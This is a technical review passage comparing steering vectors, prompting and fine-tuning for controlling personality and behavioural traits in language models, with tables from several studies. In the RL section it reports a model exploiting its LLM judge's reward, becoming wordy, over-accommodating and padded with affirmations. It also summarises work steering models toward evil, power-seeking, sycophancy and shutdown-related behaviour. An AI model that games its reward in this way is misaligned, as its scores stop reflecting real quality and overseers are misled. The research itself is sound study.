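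The upper-bound claim also assumes that the judge gives high scores to text like the training examples. This may not hold for personality. To build its training data, *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) fine-tuned models on 846,304 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's personality scores. An extravert's post about a late train shows how an extravert writes, but an LLM judge may not rate it as outgoing. A model that imitates real extraverts could therefore score lower than one that plays the role of an extravert.

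A fine-tuned model can score much higher than a prompted one when the judge was trained on data from the same source. *BIG5-CHAT* also trained a classifier on the Facebook posts and used it to check whether generated posts showed the intended trait level. The classifier's label matched the intended level for 80.4% of posts from the fine-tuned generators, against 59.2% for GPT-4o-mini with a prompt. The two methods used different underlying models, so this isn't a clean comparison of training with prompting. But the gap is much larger than the one between SFT and a detailed prompt on PersonalityBench, where the judge is a general-purpose model with a rubric.

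The data and the optimisation also have to be good enough for the model to imitate the demonstrations closely. With too few examples, too few training steps or a badly chosen learning rate, θ_SFT will score below even the demonstrations.

Finally, the part of the model that the developer trains has to be able to produce the change. The argument at the start of this section concerned all the weights, but the PersonalityBench baseline trains only LoRA matrices of rank 8. Its score can't exceed the best score possible with such matrices, which may be lower than the best score possible with all the weights. A change of tone is simple enough that rank 8 is probably sufficient, so this limit is likely to matter less in practice than the choice of examples.

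### Better control or exaggeration?

The invented comparison of 4.9 with 4.6 also assumes that one number can measure control. A higher trait score always counts as better, because the scale has no rating for "too much". But a developer who wrote demonstrations at 4.6 may have wanted exactly that much cheerfulness, and a customer with a complaint might find 4.9 far too cheerful. If the developer's target is 4.6, the fine-tuned model has an error of 0 and the steered model has an error of 0.3.

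Emotion experiments in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* show that a higher score can have drawbacks. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The free-text column is the share of open-ended answers that GPT-4o labelled with the intended emotion. In the multiple-choice test, the model picked its current emotion from a list.

| | Free text | Multiple choice | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
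| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

Which method is the "upper bound" depends on the measure. The vector at strength 0.80 has the highest free-text score, well above SFT, but its fluency is 2.4 out of 5. The paper treats such cases as failures of method and excludes settings with fluency below 4, which leaves the prompt with the highest free-text score. SFT is the most fluent of the steered models, but the vector at two middle layers is far better than SFT at multiple choice.

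Like vectors, prompts can exaggerate a trait. On one of the paper's personality tests, a prompt with examples pushed nearly every answer to the top rating, which the paper treats as a loss of variety in the model's behaviour.

Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested control in the stricter sense, where the developer asks for a particular amount of a trait. They gave each agent a target between 0 and 100 for each of the Big Five personality traits and had two agents with different targets talk for ten turns. Human raters then judged which agent showed more of a trait and how natural the dialogue was. They identified the right agent 78.5% of the time when the agents were controlled with steering vectors, and 73.3% when they were prompted. But they rated the steered dialogues 20.2 out of 100 for naturalness, compared with 74.4 for the prompted ones.

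Steering also missed the requested amounts. When the steered model answered personality questionnaires, its scores had a typical error (root mean square) of 28.8 points, about the same as the 28.9 expected from a model that always aimed for 50. FATE-5, a trained method, had an error of 10.5, but its training had included other questionnaires, an advantage the steering vectors lacked. The steering baseline was also Cho and colleagues' version of Feng and colleagues' method, with vectors at several middle layers instead of one, so better settings might have produced more natural text. Even so, the results show that a method can make a trait easy to recognise while giving the developer little control over how much of it appears.

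### Would training on the judge's score give a truer ceiling?

If J is the score that matters, the obvious candidate for a ceiling is a model trained to maximise J. Reinforcement learning (RL) can train such a model. The model writes responses, receives a reward for each, and learns to write more of the kind that earns high rewards. If the reward is the judge's rating, the training objective is the same as the reported score. A perfect optimiser would then reach the maximum by definition, but a real training run might fall short.

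It is not obvious why RL should beat imitation when both start from the same data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that turning the data into a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the model being trained cannot create any. The best supported of the explanations they tested was that judging is often easier than generating. A simple judge is easy to learn, and RL then only has to search among the models that this judge would rate highly. This may hold for manner, since most people can recognise a witty reply more easily than they can write one. RL may add little for traits that a model already shows whenever someone asks.

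Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative that takes less compute. It trains on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. *BIG5-CHAT* took the rejected responses from the opposite pole of the trait, so when the preferred reply was outgoing, the rejected one was reserved. DPO thus learns from the contrast between the poles, much as a steering vector does, while SFT trains on only one pole at a time. Lambert associates preference training mainly with style, and SFT mainly with format and basic instruction-following. These are reasons to expect DPO to set a higher ceiling for personality than SFT.

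The evidence on whether SFT or DPO works better is mixed. *BIG5-CHAT* found "no substantial difference between SFT and DPO" on personality questionnaires, but with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, both scored so close to the ends of the scale that there was hardly any room for a difference. On reasoning tests with the same model, DPO averaged 48.3% for the high poles and 53.4% for the low poles, against about 60% and 59% for SFT and 54.5% for the unmodified model. In the emotion experiments, DPO did worse than SFT on all three measures in the table, though the two runs used different data. DPO did better in FATE-5. When Cho and colleagues replaced its DPO stage with SFT on the preferred responses, trait accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, and naturalness fell slightly.

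A more serious problem with RL on a judge's score is that the model may learn to exploit the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to continue everyday conversations as a person would. An LLM judge compared each response with the person's actual reply and rewarded it for having the same meaning and including the same information. The reward rose steadily during training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering.

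People saw no such improvement. In a blind test on 100 conversations, two annotators chose between the model's line and the one the person actually said. A model as good as the human speakers would win about half the time. The untrained model won 36.5% of comparisons and the SFT model 47.25%, but the models trained on the judge's score won none. They had become wordy and over-accommodating, and padded their replies with affirmations. Gandhi and colleagues tried several rubrics without solving the problem. They also dropped a reward for matching the person's style, because the judge's ratings of style agreed poorly with people's.

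The judge in this experiment was the same small model that was being trained, and a stronger judge would be harder to fool. The task was also to predict what people say, not to express a trait. But the same risk applies when the task is to express a trait. A model rewarded only for extraversion might fill every answer with exclamation marks and claims that it loves parties. Its score would be a ceiling on what the judge can be made to accept, and could be well above the score of any answer a person would want.

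A broader reward helps, but researchers must again decide what it should count. For its DPO pairs, FATE-5 scored each response by its naturalness minus λ times its distance from the target personality, and Cho and colleagues used different judges for training and evaluation. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased trait accuracy from 75.3% to 78.7% but cut naturalness from 43.0 to 32.5. Each model scores higher on one measure, so neither is an upper bound for the other. A reward-trained model is probably the better candidate for an upper bound on a particular score, as long as researchers choose the score before training and check the result with people or with judges not used in training.

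### SFT as a reference

The SFT column is still useful. For a developer who already has good examples, SFT is the obvious alternative to steering, and its score shows how much would be lost by not training. SFT also has an advantage over training on a judge's score. It copies its examples, so the developer can read them to see roughly what the model will become. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, where the aim was to sound like the people in the data, SFT came within three percentage points of an even contest (50%) with them. The only method that did better (49.75%) combined reasoning with the same goal of predicting the real responses, and a lead of 2.5 points on 100 conversations is too small to mean much.

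The comparison would be more useful if it tested each method at several strengths instead of one. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* plots emotional expression against text quality for different steering coefficients and different numbers of SFT training steps. More training steps made the SFT model's text more expressive and kept its quality high, while larger coefficients quickly made the steered text worse. Such a plot shows which method produces more emotional text at a given level of quality, without treating either one as the limit.

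## How can adding a vector do the work of training?

Feng and colleagues got nearly the same results as SFT using only one vector of 4,096 numbers for each pole of a trait, the same for every question. The arithmetic of a layer partly explains why this was enough.

### A steering vector is a bias term

Much of a layer's work consists of linear steps. Each step multiplies an input vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias:

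z = Wh + b

The last step of a layer's feed-forward network has this form, and the model adds its output z directly to the residual stream. Steering at that point adds αv:

z = Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

The right-hand side describes an ordinary layer with the bias b + αv. A developer who steers every token could therefore store αv among the model's weights and get exactly the same behaviour, with no extra work per request. (Llama models leave out the bias, so αv would be the entire bias.) Steering only the answer is slightly different, because a bias also acts on the prompt's tokens.

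LoRA changes the matrix:

z = (W + BA)h + b = Wh + b + BAh

The added term BAh contains h, so it differs from one input to the next.

Suppose, for example, that each token is represented by only two numbers, and that adding the vector (2, 0) makes the model warmer. Let the LoRA matrices have rank 1, with A = (0.5, 0.5) and B a column containing 2 and 0. Then A averages the token's two numbers, and multiplying by B gives the warmth vector scaled by that average.

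| Input h | The vector adds | LoRA adds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (1.2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2.2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −0.6) | (2, 0) | (−1.6, 0) |

Suppose the first two inputs come from customer complaints and the third comes from a request for computer code. The vector and LoRA have nearly the same effect on the first two. On the third, the vector also makes the model warm, while LoRA has no effect. On the fourth, LoRA makes the model colder. So LoRA can learn to be warm only in some situations, which a constant vector cannot do within this layer. The developer may not need that flexibility for a trait that should appear everywhere.

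### One formula for three methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as the same affine change. (An affine map multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector.) Their formula is:

z = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The methods differ in which parts they change. The last column below gives the number of values each method sets when W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

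| | Change | Added to the output | Values to set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning W and b | ΔW and Δb | m(ΔWh + Δb) | about 16.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 8 | ΔW = BA | mBAh | 65,536 |
| Steering vector | Δb | mΔb | 4,096 |

For a steering vector, m is the steering coefficient. In the formula, m also scales the fine-tuning update ΔW, so a developer can apply half or double ΔW after training. Results tables normally show SFT at m = 1.

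Xu and colleagues used this shared coefficient to study the trade-off between a trait's strength and the model's usefulness. For each question they took a pair of written answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then:

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference rises as the model favours the answer with the trait over the one without it, and utility falls as the combined probability of the two answers falls. For example, if both answers start with a probability of 0.2, preference is 0 and utility is −0.41. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.24 for the answer with the trait and 0.03 for the other, preference rises to 2.08, but utility falls to −0.99 because some probability has moved to other text.

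They varied m on two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathy and power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. All three kinds of change produced similar curves. Preference rose in a nearly straight line while m was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell in either direction.

The proposed explanation is that activations from ordinary text lie close to a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of possible activations, and that later layers can reliably process only points near it. Adding a small vector changes the trait while keeping activations near the surface, but adding a large one moves them too far away, and the text gets worse. Curves derived from this idea fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. However, the curve for preference has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is only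 weak evidence that the surface exists.

The similarity between the methods is more certain because it does not depend on the theory. It suggests that garbled text at high coefficients is not unique to steering, since scaling up a fine-tuned change does similar damage. However, the measure of utility is narrow, because a good answer in different words counts against the model, just as nonsense does.

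### Matching fine-tuning to first order

Since fine-tuning shifts each input by a different amount, a constant vector generally cannot copy it exactly. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out when a more general change to the activations can do so. Their derivation is easiest to follow for a simple feed-forward network:

y = W₂φ(W₁h)

Here φ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number separately. Steering the input by a small amount Δh changes the output by

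Δy ≈ W₂DW₁Δh

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of φ at each current value. This is a first-order approximation, which keeps terms proportional to Δh and drops its square and higher powers. Fine-tuning both matrices by small amounts gives

Δy ≈ W₂D(ΔW₁)h + (ΔW₂)φ(W₁h)

Steering the input matches the first term if W₁Δh = (ΔW₁)h, but it does not directly supply the second term, which comes from changing W₂. Steering the network's output can supply it, because the added vector can include any change in y. Current models use a more complicated, gated network, but the conclusion is the same.

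Adila and colleagues prefer to steer later still, after the layer has added its updates to the residual stream. In one Llama model, the feed-forward output was only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's full output. Steering the full output also affects the contributions of attention and earlier layers.

At this point in the model, adding a vector can always match fine-tuning exactly. The vector is the fine-tuned model's residual stream minus the original model's. Computing it requires the fine-tuned model and a new vector for every token, so the exact match is useful as a theoretical target, and the practical question is how well a simpler method can approximate it.

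Their simpler version trains two small matrices at every layer, one to reduce the residual stream to eight numbers and the other to turn those numbers into an update. They compared it with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on four models and six tests of reading, common sense, mathematics and long-range structure. Average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, with only about 0.04% as many trained parameters. Some individual gaps were larger. On ListOps, a long-context test, Qwen 3 4B scored 74.0% with the small matrices and 77.1% with full fine-tuning.

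In a further experiment, closer to a test of how a model answers, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions and its answers were compared with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The two steered versions won 11.0% and 11.3% of comparisons, and full supervised fine-tuning won 11.5%. With standard errors of about half a percentage point, these results are indistinguishable.

Gradient descent chose these updates, so the results show what a change to the activations can express, but not whether a training-free recipe would find that change. The updates also depended on the input, unlike an ordinary steering vector. When Adila and colleagues trained one constant vector per layer instead, the average shortfall grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points, and Qwen fell 11.8 points short on ListOps. The tables that compare these methods with SFT on the six tests omit the scores before training, so readers cannot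 calculate the share of the gap closed.

They describe the theoretical link as "local and first-order", and warn that it may fail when the changes are large. Suppose φ replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone, and its input is currently 0.5. Lowering the input by 0.2 lowers the output to 0.3, which matches the slope at 0.5. Lowering the input by 2 would give −1.5 if the slope stayed the same, but the output is 0. In steering, a coefficient large enough to make a trait obvious may therefore be too large for the approximation to hold.

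Linear updates did about as well as nonlinear ones in Qwen models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. Adila and colleagues take this as support for the first-order analysis, but the support is indirect because training could have compensated for errors in the approximation.

Their analysis also suggests that fine-tuning cannot do everything steering can. Suppose a layer computes x + W₂F(x), where x is the incoming residual stream and F(x) represents the values inside the feed-forward network. Fine-tuning W₂ changes only the second term, while steering that multiplies the layer's output by a trained matrix changes both terms together. Neither method can do everything the other can, so training both can help. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Gemma-3-1B scored 24.4% with both, against 23.4% with full SFT. The gain is small, and on some other tests the combination did worse than one of the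 two methods alone.

### Learned and extracted vectors

Xu and colleagues compared two vectors added in the same place, one learned by gradient descent and one extracted by subtracting averages. Both changes have the same form, so the comparison separates the form of a change from the way researchers find it. They also trained a LoRA adapter and a full weight matrix on the same data. Each cell below gives the result for Gemma-2-9B, then for Qwen2.5-7B. All the learned methods in the table used the SFT loss. The concept scores combine the strength of the concept with fluency and instruction following.

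| | Psychopathy (%) | Power-seeking (0–4) | AxBench concepts (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 50 / 50 | 1.87 / 2.24 | 0.50 / 0.47 |
| Extracted vector | 53 / 55 | 2.95 / 3.17 | 1.06 / 1.00 |
| Learned vector | 97 / 97 | 3.30 / 3.58 | 1.45 / 1.58 |
| LoRA | 100 / 99 | 3.41 / 3.05 | 1.52 / 1.32 |
| Weight matrix | 100 / 97 | 3.50 / 3.53 | 1.45 / 1.13 |

The learned vector roughly matched the other two trained methods and often beat them on Qwen. The extracted vector was much weaker on psychopathy and on the AxBench concepts, where it closed 55% of the gap to LoRA on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. It did better on power-seeking, closing 70% of the gap on Gemma and 115% on Qwen, where LoRA did unusually badly.

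The table shows that a constant vector can produce much more of a trait than the vector found by subtracting averages. All of the changes compared were at a single layer, and a LoRA adapter across the whole model might have scored higher, so the table doesn't show that one vector can replace ordinary fine-tuning.

The training objective also mattered more than the form of the change. On Gemma, a vector trained with a version of DPO scored 1.93 on power-seeking, barely above the unmodified model. A vector of the same size scored 3.62 with SPLIT, an objective that Xu and colleagues designed. SPLIT trains on both answers in each pair, to keep the text fluent, and adds a penalty when the model's preference for the trait is too weak. Under the SFT loss, a vector, LoRA and a weight matrix all scored between 3.30 and 3.50.

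These results make Feng and colleagues' near-tie more surprising, because they used extracted vectors. Their extraction method may have been better, since they averaged over answers that the model itself wrote under detailed prompts, while Xu and colleagues used ready-made pairs of answers. PersonalityBench may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. Other trait studies have reported good results without training, including some with training-free task vectors, so extracted vectors need not be weak.

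### Translating a fine-tuned model into vectors

If averaging the activations from contrastive prompts misses part of a trait, another option is to take the vector from a model that has already learned it. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start with a LoRA adapter and multiply its weight change by a strength s. At s = 0 the model is unmodified, and at s = 1 the adapter has its full effect. For an input x, the activation at a given layer is approximately

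h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · h′(x, 0)

where h′(x, 0) is the rate at which the activation changes as s rises from 0. This rate still depends on x, so they average it over M prompts to get a constant vector:

v = (1/M) Σₘ h′(xₘ, 0)

The method makes two approximations, and Kunda and colleagues give a bound for the error in each. Replacing a curve with a straight line causes an error that grows with the curvature and with s². Replacing many different shifts with their average causes a second error, whose mean square is at most L²Q²/2. L is the greatest distance between any two inputs, and Q is the limit on how quickly the shift can change between inputs. In the two-dimensional example, averaging the shifts for the two customer complaints gives (2.1, 0), which suits both. Averaging the shifts for the first complaint and the request for code gives (1, 0), which is too weak for the complaint and too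 strong for the code request.

They tested the method on three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and pompous, archaic language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 example conversations for each style, and they trained LoRA adapters for three small models. They then tried every combination of the styles and used a trained classifier to check whether each requested style appeared in the output.

Steering at one layer produced the requested styles 46.4% of the time with HeRD-Merging and 42.6% without it. HeRD-Merging is a way of combining adapters that adds trained corrections and is designed to keep the curvature low. The best of five existing steering methods reached 30.3%, and contrastive activation addition, which subtracts averages, reached 27.4%. Most of the advantage came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the new method scored 64.7% and the best alternative 25.4%. Its lead over the best alternative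 was only 3.3 points on Mistral-7B and 0.7 points on Gemma-4-E2B.

The comparison with the adapters themselves shows how much the translation loses. Here the vectors act at all layers, as the adapters do:

| | Vectors, all styles | Adapters, all styles | Vectors, analogies | Adapters, analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.2% | 92.4% | 66.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 78.9% | 0.3% | 76.0% |
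| Gemma-4-E2B | 34.3% | 68.5% | 0.3% | 61.5% |

The vectors kept most of the effect on Qwen, about half on Gemma and less than half on Mistral. Analogies almost disappeared on Gemma and Mistral. An analogy has to fit the subject of the question, so it may need a shift that varies with the input. But this can't fully explain the loss, because constant vectors produced analogies on Qwen. Kunda and colleagues also tested each style only at full strength or switched off, and a higher coefficient might have recovered more of the effect.

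The fine-tuned model is a sensible benchmark here because the vectors approximate it. But the method starts from a fine-tuned adapter, so it still requires training. Its main advantage is that a developer can add the resulting vectors together and adjust each one while the model runs.

### A contrast from image models

Image generators show more clearly how a constant shift can reproduce what training did. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Other developers had used reinforcement learning to make these models better at tasks such as writing requested words inside a picture. Meral and colleagues left the original model's weights unchanged and added a set of vectors to the outputs of its layers, using the same set for every prompt. They used gradient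 descent to fit the vectors to the predictions of the model trained with reinforcement learning, without using the reward.

On six image models, the fitted vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward. Vectors made by averaging the difference in activations between the two models recovered 12% to 79%. In some cases the averaged vectors mainly needed a larger coefficient. On PickScore, which predicts human preferences, scaling them up raised their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For writing words in images, a larger coefficient would not have been enough, because the averaged vectors pointed mostly in the wrong direction. The part of the fitted vectors at right angles to them kept 96% of the gain.

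One shift can help a model write whatever words the prompt asks for. The vectors contain no information about the prompt, so the original model must supply the words. In the model that Meral and colleagues examined, the shift changed what the image part took from the text part. When they blocked this change, only 20.5% of the improvement in writing words remained. Blocking the same route in the model trained with reinforcement learning left 26.4%. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards things it can already compute.

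Constant vectors copied supervised fine-tuning on new subjects less well. Meral and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on ten pictures each of six fictional people, then fitted vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, while a LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters recovered 81% to 91%. For four other subjects, with existing public adapters, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain and the LoRA adapter 94% to 100%. The vectors captured the general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat. When the image models had instead been trained with reinforcement learning, a LoRA adapter of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors.

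The difference may have more to do with what the models learned than with the type of training. The original model could already write some words correctly, but it had no information about a new face. Testing SFT on a style the model already knew would help separate the two explanations, but Meral and colleagues did not do this. If what the models learned matters more, constant vectors should work better for a personality that a language model can already play on request than for a persona that depends on unfamiliar facts.

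## Have other trait studies found training-free methods level with training?

The near-tie between PERSONA and SFT comes from one benchmark and one model. Since 2023, other researchers have compared training-free methods with fine-tuning on traits such as truthfulness, sycophancy and malice. The training-free methods did better than fine-tuning in many of these comparisons and much worse in others.

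### Early comparisons

One of the first such studies, *Inference-Time Intervention* (June 2023), aimed to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which each bring in different information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a small classifier on each head's activations to find the heads that best separated true answers from false ones. They then steered 48 heads by adding to each a vector that pointed from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

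The phrase "upper bound" already appears in this paper, sixteen months before Deng and colleagues used "upper limit", but with a narrower meaning. For their SFT baseline, the researchers trained all the weights, because earlier work suggested that this was an upper bound for lighter forms of training such as LoRA. They did not present it as a limit on steering, and steering scored higher. Each method could use 5% of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, or about 41:

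| | Truthful and informative | Truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| SFT | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Prompt with examples | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Prompt with examples, plus steering | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Steering closed 232% of the gap on the main score, but only 113% on truthfulness alone, so most of its lead came from informativeness. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. Steering also changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text more than SFT did, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.40 compared with 0.01. Also, 41 questions are very few for training seven billion weights.

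*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* followed in December 2023. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Turner, one of the paper's authors, wrote that a single sycophancy vector could "outperform supervised finetuning". His team made the vector from multiple-choice questions with a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic option. They also fine-tuned one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to choose the letter of the sycophantic option on the same questions. They then used Claude 2 to judge how often each model gave sycophantic answers in free text. The rate was 8% for the unmodified model, 12.5% after fine-tuning, 22% with the vector and 32.5% with both.

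The fine-tuned model learned its task, choosing the intended letter on more than 95% of new multiple-choice questions, but little of this carried over to free text. Turner's explanation is that training on the letter A has almost no further effect once the model gives A a probability near 1. A steering vector is computed from the difference between the model's activations after A and after B, and these can still differ in ways that affect how the model writes.

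Commenters objected that the original dispute had been about reducing sycophancy. When the aim was to reduce it, fine-tuning cut the rate to 2%, steering to 1%, and the two together to 2%. Turner replied that both methods had already reached roughly zero, so the results couldn't show whether steering added anything.

The paper itself covers seven behaviours, and most of its results favour fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated free-text answers from 0 to 10, with a steering coefficient of 1:

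| | Unmodified | Steered | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Accepting correction | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

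Steering beat fine-tuning only on short-term rewards and sycophancy, and the sycophancy result came from a failed training run. The fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic option on 44% of test questions, worse than guessing. When the aim was to reduce a behaviour, fine-tuning lowered the score further on four of the seven behaviours, and steering did so on the other three. The two methods did not differ much in the compute they needed. Making a vector took about five minutes on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning a model took about ten minutes on two.

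*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the version published at a conference in 2024, makes a milder claim than Turner's post, describing steering as effective "over and on top of" fine-tuning. This fits the table better. Adding the vector to the fine-tuned model raised the score on three behaviours.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

In September 2026, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues published a much fuller comparison, *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They started from task vectors, which are the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Developers can add a task vector to a model to strengthen a behaviour, subtract it to weaken the behaviour, or add several together. But making a task vector requires fine-tuning a model first, so Perin and colleagues wanted a weight change that allowed the same arithmetic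 without training.

They first make steering vectors the same way as persona vectors, using five pairs of system prompts and 20 questions. An LLM judge discards incoherent answers and those that don't match their prompt. They compute a separate vector s for each layer they want to edit and scale it to length 1. They also record μ, the average input to the weight matrix W that they will change.

The next step is a singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple pieces:

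W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece detects how much of the direction vᵢ is present in the input, multiplies it by the strength σᵢ, and writes the result along the output direction uᵢ. The edit keeps the input directions and strengths but replaces all the output directions with s:

q = Σᵢ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

W ← W + α s qᵀ

For an input h, the edited matrix adds α(q·h)s to its usual output. The addition always lies along the steering vector, but its size depends on the input. In the previous section's notation, this is a rank-1 LoRA update with B = s and A = qᵀ, except that the values come from a formula rather than from gradient descent.

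Suppose W doubles the first of two input numbers and leaves the second unchanged. Its input directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 2 and 1. If the average input is (1, −0.5), the signs are plus and minus, so q = (2, −1). For the average input, q·h is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so a coefficient of 0.04 adds 0.1 times the steering vector. For an input of (1, 2), q·h is 0, so the coefficient adds nothing. For (−1, 0.5), q·h is −2.5, so it subtracts 0.1 times the steering vector.

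Perin and colleagues prove three properties of the update U = s qᵀ:

1. **It has the same size as W.** The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is equal for U and W. Both come to √(Σσᵢ²). A coefficient of 0.04 therefore always means a change 4% as large as the matrix it modifies.
2. **It pushes the average input towards the trait.** Uμ = cs, where c = Σσᵢ|μ·vᵢ|, which is never negative. The signs in the formula for q are there to ensure this.
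3. **It is linear in the steering vector.** With the same μ, adding the updates for two traits gives the update for the sum of their vectors. In practice, μ comes from each trait's own data, so this holds only approximately.

These properties describe what the edit does to one layer's output. An experiment is needed to find out whether pushing along s makes the model's answers more sycophantic, because that depends on the quality of the steering vector.

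### The fine-tuned comparison

Perin and colleagues tested three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They edited the matrices that write the attention output into the residual stream, in 6 to 17 layers, and tried coefficients from 0.01 to 0.05.

To make the task vectors, they fine-tuned each model on its own filtered answers to the prompts that called for the trait. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data), with LoRA matrices of rank 32 on all linear layers. They also trained the parts of the model that convert tokens to vectors and back. Adding the whole task vector to the original model gives the fine-tuned model. They list no multiplier for task vectors among their tuned settings, so this column of the results is probably ordinary SFT.

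The second trained method is contrastive weight steering (CWS), which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced in 2025. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on answers with the trait and another on answers without it, then uses the difference between their weights. Training was lighter here, with at most 100 steps and one-fifth the learning rate. Perin and colleagues then multiplied the weight difference by a number k, trying 11 values from 1 to 20. The chosen values ranged from 4 to 18, so the final edit was at least four times as large as the difference that training produced.

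TFTV is the training-free edit. GPT-4.1-mini scored ten answers to each of 20 questions. For every method with adjustable settings, Perin and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest trait score with a coherence score of at least 70. The "prompted" column gives the unmodified model's score when a system prompt calls for the trait. They measured this score for a later experiment.

| | Unmodified | Prompted | Steering | TFTV | Task vector | CWS |
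|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 95.42 | 14.06 | 63.26 | 95.62 | 90.67 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.03 | 97.53 | 61.51 | 98.55 | 94.54 | 99.09 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.60 | 92.06 | 63.86 | 94.64 | 89.55 | 87.13 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 69.85 | 8.58 | 61.96 | 74.45 | 65.64 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.46 | 79.94 | 88.96 | 99.80 | 73.98 | 99.96 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.35 | 64.72 | 90.46 | 89.78 | 60.13 | 91.02 |

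The training-free edit beat the task vector in four of six cases, losing only on evil, with both models. It closed 153% of the gap for sycophancy on Qwen ((89.78 − 4.35) / (60.13 − 4.35)) and 66% for evil on Llama (63.26 / 95.62). Ordinary steering beat the task vector on two Qwen traits but on none of the Llama traits.

The training-free edit beat CWS only on Llama sycophancy, although it came within 1.3 points on three other traits. With CWS as the reference, the same edit's share of the gap for Qwen sycophancy falls from 153% to 99%. Averaged over all six cases, CWS scored 88.9, the training-free edit 84.7, the task vector 81.4 and steering 54.6.

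The task vector's scores are within 6 points of the prompted model's in every row. Imitation would produce this pattern, since the prompted model wrote the training examples. The filter should have made those examples somewhat stronger than the "prompted" column indicates, but the fine-tuned models still scored near the unfiltered level. On Qwen, the prompts drew out less of each trait, and so did SFT. The other three methods had a multiplier that could make a trait stronger than it was in the examples, and all three went well past that level for hallucination and sycophancy on Qwen.

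The need for coherent text limited how strong the edit could be. Its two scores for the evil trait came with coherence scores of 70.55 and 70.93, barely above the minimum. The search had included larger coefficients, which must have produced either less coherent text or no more of the trait. Some of the edit's wins also came with lower coherence. For hallucination on Llama, it beat the task vector by 4 points, but its coherence score was 73.9, compared with 89.4 for the task vector.

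Ordinary steering may have done worse partly because it acted at a single layer. Perin and colleagues therefore compared steering with their edit applied only at layer 16, over a range of coefficients, and the edit still gave a better trade-off between trait score and MMLU accuracy. They conclude that the advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights. But that alone can't explain it, because a constant vector stored as a bias behaves just like steering. More likely, the edit does better because what it adds to the activations varies with the input.

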